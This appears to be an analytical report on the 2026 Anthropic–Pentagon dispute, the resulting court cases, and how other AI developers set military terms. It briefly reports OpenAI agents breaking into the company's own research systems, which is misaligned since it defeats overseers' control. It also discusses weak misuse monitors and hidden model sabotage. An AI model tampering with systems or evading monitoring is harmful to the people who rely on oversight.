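Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed a model, Anthropic could not change it or shut it down. It had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before approving. If an official had broken the policy, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a partner, an insider or the press.

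### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

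Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research, Emil Michael, exchanged draft terms from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He wrote that Anthropic based its limits on its knowledge of how its models fail, and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

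The two sides also disagreed about exceptions to Anthropic's limits. According to Michael, the company's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time for permission to cross one of them. Anthropic could see an offer to make exceptions as flexibility, but Michael took it to mean that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

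A military operation then added to the distrust. Michael later said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in it while talking to a software vendor. According to RedState, press reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The government's evidence does not establish whether the executive was worried about the law, the morality of the operation or Claude's ability to do the task. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use, and he wrote that the existing terms clearly permitted it. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic would interfere with an operation, though officers understandably disliked a supplier asking about one.

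On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

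Amodei publicly refused the demand on 26 February. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to it. He accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said his exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

### The ban

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts. OpenAI reached its own agreement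 with the Pentagon at about the same time.

Michael finished the formal justification, a four-page risk memorandum, on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the supply-chain risk designation. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal on a new contract. The Pentagon then told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to CGTN (2026), no American company had previously been publicly designated a supply-chain risk under these procurement laws.

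Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had designated the company under two laws. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the designation under the other law, together with Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February, in a trial court in California.

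| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Early ruling | Court blocks the measures, 26 March | Court refuses to suspend the designation, 8 April |
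| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction | Anthropic's request for a rehearing undecided |

### The California ruling

The law in the California case, section 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons or the command of forces. As Lawfare explains, the secretary must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered. The law does not let him bar a company from working with other agencies, or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it.

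Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March. She called it "Orwellian" to suggest that disagreeing with the government could make an American company a potential saboteur (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its main claims, rejecting the argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also dismissed some claims against particular agencies.

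Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, while Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them in negotiations. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all commercial activity with the company. The government had also broken its own procedures. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures.

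The government's explanation of the danger also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it lacked the access to do either, the government argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future model before delivery. In Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*, Anthropic describes the designation as "in search of a justification". A supplier could in principle hide something in a model that testers would miss, and Anthropic's own Risk Reports treat hidden sabotage as a serious problem. But this risk applies to every developer's models, and the government offered no evidence that Anthropic was more likely than others to do this.

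The First Amendment protects a company from punishment for what it says about public affairs. To establish retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Lin found that it had shown all three. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech, and Lin found that it had failed to prove this.

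She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond before losing a legal right. The measures damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to be considered for federal work. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it had sued. In its brief in the Washington case, Anthropic (2026) says it did not receive the written determination at issue in that case until 19 March. Earlier notice might have mattered, because the company could have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that Anthropic had access to installed models. The government had not shown that the matter was too urgent for it to give notice first, and it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

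The ruling protects Anthropic from punishment for its views, but it doesn't require the Pentagon to accept the company's two limits. The Pentagon can still choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

The government had appealed against the March injunction to a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to put that case on hold until the Washington ruling. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports no further action in the California case since the permanent injunction.

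### The Washington ruling

The second lawsuit went worse for Anthropic from the start. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation during the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of managing military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

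On 25 September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the designation. The decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in section 4713. Anthropic argued that the word should imply hostility because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Katsas read it more broadly, reasoning that Anthropic deliberately controls what Claude will do by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the law does not require a bad motive. He wrote that the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

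The majority's decision did not depend on the abandoned claim that Anthropic could control installed models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority relied on Anthropic's training of the model, the possibility of updates, and occasions when Claude had refused government requests. If those refusals are the ones the government cited in California, they are weak evidence, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

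Katsas's reasoning also departs from the parties' dispute, which concerned two contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically. Katsas relied instead on behaviour that the company trains into its models. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to any of them. National Law Review suggests that the reasoning could extend to any software company able to send updates or cut off a customer that does not pay.

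Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith. The secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But the majority accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" because examining Claude's uses one system at a time would take time and money, and if that reason is enough, the requirement will seldom stop a designation.

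On due process, the majority held that Anthropic could object after the designation because the government needed to act quickly. Henderson did not decide the constitutional questions, because she thought the law did not authorise the designation.

CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. That claim is hard to accept if the majority's reading covers ordinary commercial software. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in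 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that all its judges would probably hear the case. He noted that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The ban covers contractors' use of Claude "as part of the performance" of a contract. It is unclear whether that includes an accounting program built on Claude that a contractor uses for all its business, and some companies may remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe.

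### Why the courts disagreed about the motive

Both courts considered much the same events but reached opposite conclusions about retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's reasoning at length. Anthropic had argued publicly for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons. It acted only when he refused the contract term, so Katsas concluded that the refusal was the cause.

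Lin also emphasised that the refusal was long-standing. The two limits had applied for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and raised no concern about its supply chain. The private negotiations stayed polite, and Hegseth threatened a designation only after the dispute reached the press. The penalties followed one day after Amodei's public statement.

Katsas better explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, since Hegseth had demanded the same term from all suppliers. But a failed contract does not explain why housing regulators had to stop using Claude, or why contractors had to end unrelated business with Anthropic. Those measures look much more like punishment. Lin was reviewing them, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, so the rulings conflict less than they first appear to.

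The government's later dealings with Anthropic also make it less plausible that officials really feared sabotage. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. Four days after the Washington ruling, Amodei joined Trump in signing the White House accord on AI safety.

Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. Katsas was sceptical about the damage to its reputation, noting that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. But most of the measures had been blocked since March, so the valuation is weak evidence of what the full ban would have done. A smaller supplier might have gone out of business before it could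 win in court.

### The argument for the Pentagon

The legal cases did not settle whether a company should limit what a government may lawfully do with its product. The Pentagon's argument has four premises:

1. Elected leaders, acting within the law, should decide how the armed forces operate.
2. The law already forbids unlawful uses, so a contract for "all lawful uses" permits only what the public's representatives have allowed.
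3. A supplier that rules out some lawful uses takes part of that decision for itself.
4. Commanders must know that their tools will work, and a supplier's limits make this uncertain.

One argument holds that the Pentagon should buy AI only from companies that allow every lawful use. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, relied on one of its premises when he said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

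The fourth premise is stronger than Anthropic's supporters sometimes admit, because it is unclear how the limits apply in some cases. Suppose a drone loses contact with its operator after the operator has approved a target, and its software then has to choose between two vehicles. An officer might not know whether this counts as autonomous warfare, and could not wait for a company's lawyers to decide.

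Even so, a limit that both sides know before they sign is different from a veto during an operation. The Pentagon could use Claude for intelligence analysis and another system for autonomous weapons. It could also define the doubtful cases in the contract, and the two sides exchanged drafts for months to do that. Anthropic had no switch to stop an operation, but requiring the Pentagon to phone it for exceptions would have given it more influence than it needed.

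The argument also does not justify everything the Pentagon did. The Pentagon can decline to buy from a supplier whose terms it finds unacceptable, and Anthropic had offered to help it stop using Claude. The government replied that ending its own contract would not remove Claude from other contractors' products. That is a fair reason to keep Claude out of subcontractors' Pentagon work, although Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could probably do this. It is not a reason to label the company a security threat or to interfere with its other customers.

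### The argument for Anthropic

Anthropic's case can also be set out in four premises:

1. Current models are not reliable enough to kill without human control, and a mistake could be grave.
2. AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.
3. A developer knows how its own models fail.
4. A seller may decide which uses it will support, and the buyer may go elsewhere.

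Anthropic concludes that it may exclude these two uses even where they are lawful.

An invented example illustrates the second premise. Suppose an analyst needs one hour to compile a profile of one person's purchases, movements and contacts from data the government may lawfully hold. Profiling 100 million people would then take 50,000 analysts a year, at 2,000 hours each. If a model could produce each profile for ten cents, all of them would cost $10 million. The cost of labour would no longer protect most people from being profiled, even though the law had not changed.

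The Pentagon can answer the reliability argument by saying that it tests every model before use and can judge for itself whether a weapon works. Its test scenarios resemble planned operations that Anthropic cannot see. Models also improve, so the reliability argument justifies only a temporary limit, and Anthropic would need to say what test result would persuade it to lift the ban on autonomous weapons. Anthropic's stronger reply is that a developer need not sell a product for a use in which it expects the product to fail, even if the customer accepts the risk.

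The surveillance limit is more open to a democratic objection. If the law is out of date, Congress can change it, and nobody elected Amodei to fill gaps in it. Another company could use the same reasoning to withhold its model from a lawful operation that most voters support. Anthropic can reply that it was deciding only about its own product, and that Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. That reply holds only as long as the Pentagon has real alternatives. If a few companies supplied all the best models and agreed on the same restrictions, they would in effect be setting national policy.

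If the other suppliers accept "all lawful uses", the Pentagon can do with their models what Anthropic forbids it to do with Claude. Even if Hegseth had accepted both limits, Anthropic could not have checked whether officials respected them. The protection a refusal offers therefore depends largely on the terms that other developers accept and on whether someone outside the company can enforce them.

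## Other developers' terms for military and intelligence customers

After excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon easily found other models. It has announced agreements with eight companies to run AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. OpenAI says it kept technical control over its models, although its contract forbids little that the law allows. Google reportedly accepted that it has no veto. Earlier cases at Microsoft and Meta showed that a developer may not notice when a customer breaks its terms, and may be unable to stop it.

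### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. Hegseth had just rejected Anthropic's two limits, so observers suspected that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker, as Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* notes. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, claimed that the contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use. OpenAI named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores.

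The contract text OpenAI published prohibits less than the company's red lines. It allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from controlling autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's main rule on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and for rigorous testing, but it does not ban the weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

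OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, which would prevent the Pentagon from loosening the limits by rewriting its own directive. But the published clause on human control mentions no date, so this protection depends on OpenAI's reading or on parts of the contract it has not published.

On surveillance, the first version of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After widespread criticism, they added two sentences on 2 March. These bar the system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including deliberately tracking them with data bought from commercial sources. The limit on bought data matters because American agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant, and Anthropic had worried about this kind of lawful profiling.

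The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are still open to interpretation. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map everyone in contact with a foreign suspect, and 40 of the 200 people on the map are Americans. The Pentagon could say that it was monitoring the suspect and came across the 40 Americans by accident. OpenAI also says it was assured that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies will not use its services without a new agreement, but the added sentences it quotes do not contain that assurance.

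OpenAI relies more on technical conditions than on the contract's wording. Its models run only in the cloud, with filters that OpenAI operates and can update. OpenAI staff with security clearances help the government use the models, and the company can end the contract if the Pentagon violates its terms. Anthropic had none of this technical control over Claude Gov, so OpenAI may be able to detect misuse that Anthropic would have missed.

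A filter can detect a request to compile a profile of someone, but it cannot always determine whether that person is American, or whether an officer will review a list of targets before anyone fires. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which a cloud-only contract rules out. This argument is convincing for a drone that has lost its connection, but less so for a weapon that stays connected while a model in a data centre selects its targets.

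The public cannot check how the oversight works. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February. The contract allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations, to help officials use the system. It is unclear what the engineers could do if they saw it misused.

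Refusals are among the safeguards that OpenAI says it controls. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a version of the contract that calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded contract with the same version number. OpenAI says the released text was a draft, that it rejected this language and that the final contract does not include it. A government lawyer confirmed that the text was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for the clause, but only the signed contract could show whether OpenAI accepted it.

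In July OpenAI published principles that repeat the three red lines without the qualifications in the contract. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company also supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses and says companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". A law could bind every supplier and would not depend on a contract that the public can't read.

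### Google's pledge and its removal

Google once had a stricter public rule than either Anthropic or OpenAI. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. According to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, Google did not renew its contract and promised not to develop weapons, certain surveillance systems or technologies that undermine human rights.

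Google's pledge lasted almost seven years. On 4 February 2025 the company published new principles without it, as Fortune reported in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI development. No customer or court had to agree to the change, because Google had made the promise to the public, not to a party that could enforce it.

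In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes. The Intercept found that all four companies would also take part in simulated exercises, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and forecast the risks of future models. Google would also give seminars on responsible AI and brief officials on adversaries' use of AI. One aim of the work was to refine models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks this casts doubt on the red lines that some of the companies later announced. The phrase "autonomous systems" alone is weak evidence for that, since it could also cover supply vehicles or software that defends a network.

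Google agreed to classified work for the Pentagon in April 2026. The terms are public only because a person familiar with the deal described them to The Information, a technology news site. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", and that the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google must also help adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

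| | OpenAI, as published | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Domestic surveillance | "Shall not" be intentional | Mass surveillance "should not" take place without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control of them where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" be used for them without appropriate human oversight |
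| Safety filters | OpenAI controls them | Google helps adjust them on request |

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, says in Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* that "should not", unlike "shall not", places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. He adds that Google appears to be required to remove any technical safeguard that prevents a lawful use, and that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous targeting can sometimes be lawful. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, points out that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person between identifying a target and firing at it.

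Google says it remains committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It described the deal as an extension of an agreement made the previous November.

More than 600 employees had asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work. They argued that Google's representatives could not know how the military was using the technology on classified networks. Google signed on the day they sent their letter, and many of them learned about it from the news. Transformer reports that senior managers had repeatedly assured staff that Google would not give in to the Pentagon's demands.

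Protest led Google to leave Project Maven in 2018, and Google lost one contract as a result. In 2026, Google could see that the government had tried to cut Anthropic off from all federal business and that several competitors were ready to take the work. Project Maven also continued after Google left. Palantir now sells Maven, and according to The Decoder, the US military has used it, with support from Claude, to select targets in the conflict with Iran.

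### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft had a clear rule and enforced it, but it learned of the breach from a newspaper. In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) reported on a review of how Israel's military was using its Azure cloud and AI services in the war in Gaza. The company had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm. It found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms.

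Microsoft also explained in the statement why the review could have missed something. The company cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, and it could not see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies provide.

On 6 August The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls intercepted in mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid this use, so the company opened a second review with the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September it shut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

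Microsoft reached that decision without reading the unit's files, because it had promised customers not to access their content in such an investigation. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees that the reviewers had used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. There they found evidence about the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services, and this evidence supported parts of the report. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain under its privacy commitments.

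Microsoft presumably had some of these billing records during its first review, but large amounts of stored data do not look suspicious until someone says what the data are. Microsoft could have learned more by reading customers' files, but few hospitals or governments would use a cloud provider that did so. As a compromise, customers with high-risk uses could agree in advance to inspection by an independent body. Nothing in Microsoft's statements suggests that Israel had agreed to this.

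The enforcement also came late, fifty days after The Guardian's report. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the report, and intelligence sources said it planned to move it to Amazon's cloud, according to Guardian reporting carried by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Lawfare notes that Israeli military officials told local media the unit had backed up the data and suffered no operational damage. Those officials had a reason to play down the loss, and they did not speak on the record. Still, withdrawing a service has little effect on a customer that can copy its data and move to another provider.

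Microsoft withdrew only some services and kept its other work with Israel, including cybersecurity. Its case mostly concerned storage, but companies that supply frontier models also have trouble seeing how customers use their products. After a US airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran, Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei whether the military had used the company's tools in the attack. The Intercept reports that he did not know.

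### Meta's terms for Llama

Meta had less control than the other developers because it published the weights of its Llama models, and nobody can take back downloaded copies. Its terms of use prohibited military applications, warfare and espionage, but the prohibition worked only if users chose to follow it.

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence that they had built on an early version of Meta's Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. They had adapted the model with about 100,000 military dialogues, a small amount by the field's standards. When Reuters reported on the work that November, Meta replied that any use of its models by China's military was unauthorised and broke its terms. It also said that one outdated American model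 was unimportant to a country investing heavily in its own AI.

Meta may have been right about the military value. The paper does not show that China's army ever deployed ChatBIT, and Chinese developers have since released much stronger open models. But in its answer, Meta concedes that its terms had no effect. It had no account to close or service to switch off, and suing researchers at a Chinese military institute would have been futile.

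Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced an exception to its ban for American agencies working on defence and national security, and for contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It later extended the exception to allied countries. Before the exception, the ban had mainly restrained American agencies and their suppliers, whose lawyers would read the terms, while researchers linked to China's military ignored it. The exception removed this disadvantage for the American side but gave Meta no new way to learn what any military did with its models.

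### Why safety frameworks and AI laws miss state use

Terms of use matter so much in these cases because the developers' safety frameworks rarely cover governments as customers. The weapons thresholds in these frameworks mostly concern people with limited skill or resources, and states appear mostly as potential thieves of the model weights.

Anthropic comes closest to an exception. Its industry recommendations on automated research mention state-backed users, but it does not promise to follow those recommendations on its own.

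State use is also hard to include because thresholds measure how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. An army that already has missiles and analysts may gain little by that measure, but it gains speed and scale, for example by choosing targets or reading intercepted messages with far fewer people. Most frameworks also would not treat lawful use by a paying customer as misuse.

In the summer of 2026, the experts who grade companies for the Future of Life Institute criticised the industry's growing military work. The companies' safety frameworks barely address this work, and SaferAI's main list of risks for chatbots does not include it. Developers can answer that limits on military work belong in usage policies. But safety frameworks are public, whereas a government customer can negotiate exceptions to a usage policy in a secret contract.

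The main laws have explicit exclusions. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts uses that are exclusively for military or national security purposes, so a version of a model made only for an army would probably fall outside it. A model that a company also sells to the European public still has to meet the Act's requirements.

California's SB 53 excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. If a contract forbade a developer to disclose an incident that SB 53 required it to report, the contract would prevail.

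Suppose, with invented figures, that an army uses a model to help choose 5,000 targets in a year, that the model causes mistakes in 1% of them, and that each mistaken strike kills three civilians. The model would contribute to 150 deaths. OpenAI's framework would not cover them because it applies only to harms involving thousands of deaths or grave injuries. SB 53 covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but only if they occur in a single incident. It also would not cover lawful strikes by the federal government. The AI Act would not apply to a system built only for the army.

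California and the EU have reasons for these exclusions. EU countries keep responsibility for their own national security, and an American state has little authority over the federal government's military operations. Publishing the details of a targeting system could also help an enemy. These reasons explain why California and the EU should not supervise armies, but not why a developer's own framework should ignore some of its most powerful customers.

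### Whether military rules are enough

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who once worked on safety at OpenAI, made the best-known criticism of this gap in *Mind the Gap* (2024), written with Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West. They argue that the debate about dangerous AI has focused on hypothetical help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while armies already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. Mistakes in these uses can kill civilians or escalate a conflict.

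They also argue that developers train commercial models on huge amounts of text that include personal information, and that no reliable method stops this information from aiding surveillance or targeting. Any hostile state that obtains such a model therefore gains some of the same surveillance and targeting ability. They add that armies using commercial models are exposed to the models' weaknesses, since an enemy could plant harmful material on websites that developers use for training. They conclude that it may be necessary to keep military AI separate from commercial models and to keep personal data out of both.

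The main reply, which OpenAI makes in defending its contract, is that military use is already heavily regulated. The Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act limit surveillance, and Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to test AI in autonomous weapons under realistic conditions. Military lawyers also review new weapons. The people who apply these rules, unlike a software company, know the operation and answer to elected leaders.

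This is a good argument against letting developers approve individual operations. It is a weaker argument that the existing checks are enough, because most of them take place inside the institution that wants to use the model. A directive that requires rigorous testing also protects less if few people are left to do it. Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had recently halved its office for operational testing, and that proper tests and risk assessments usually take much longer than the schedules of the four 2025 contracts allowed.

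Khlaaf favours independent assessment over assessment by the companies themselves. She told The Intercept that developers have a conflict of interest when they forecast the risks of their own products for the Pentagon, and that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence. An assessor with a security clearance could examine military uses without publishing them, as inspectors in other fields do with secrets, but none of the published terms from OpenAI or Google provides for such an assessor.

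### The NSA asks developers to hold back

In the cases so far, governments wanted to do more with AI than a developer's rules or public promises allowed. But in 2026 the US government also asked developers to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on it. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

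It is unclear whether all of the companies paused. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies announced restrictions but no pause. They have limited access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

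The companies argue that finding the weaknesses early gives defenders time. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so others could find them too, and the companies say slowing legitimate research would not stop an adversary. The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that are designed to withstand quantum computers and do not share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

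That argument more clearly justifies finding the weaknesses than developing them into working attacks. Once defenders know they must replace the old methods, further research helps them less, while each new result is something a spy could steal. OpenAI's agents had broken into the company's own research systems in July and exposed some internal data, so the worry about theft was reasonable. But the NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may have its own reasons for wanting such discoveries kept quiet.

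The NSA's influence also seems to go beyond this request. VandeHei reports, without naming sources, that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but considers the government's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. President Trump's June order had ruled out using its testing provisions to create an approval requirement. If VandeHei's account is right, informal pressure has had some of the effect of such a requirement.

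A company can refuse an NSA request, but the agency is part of the Defense Department, which had recently won an appeals court's approval to exclude a supplier that would not accept its terms. Refusing may therefore look risky even when no law requires the company to agree. Because of the secrecy, a developer treated unfairly might have no published decision to challenge, and outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA stopped a dangerous model or merely delayed a harmless one.
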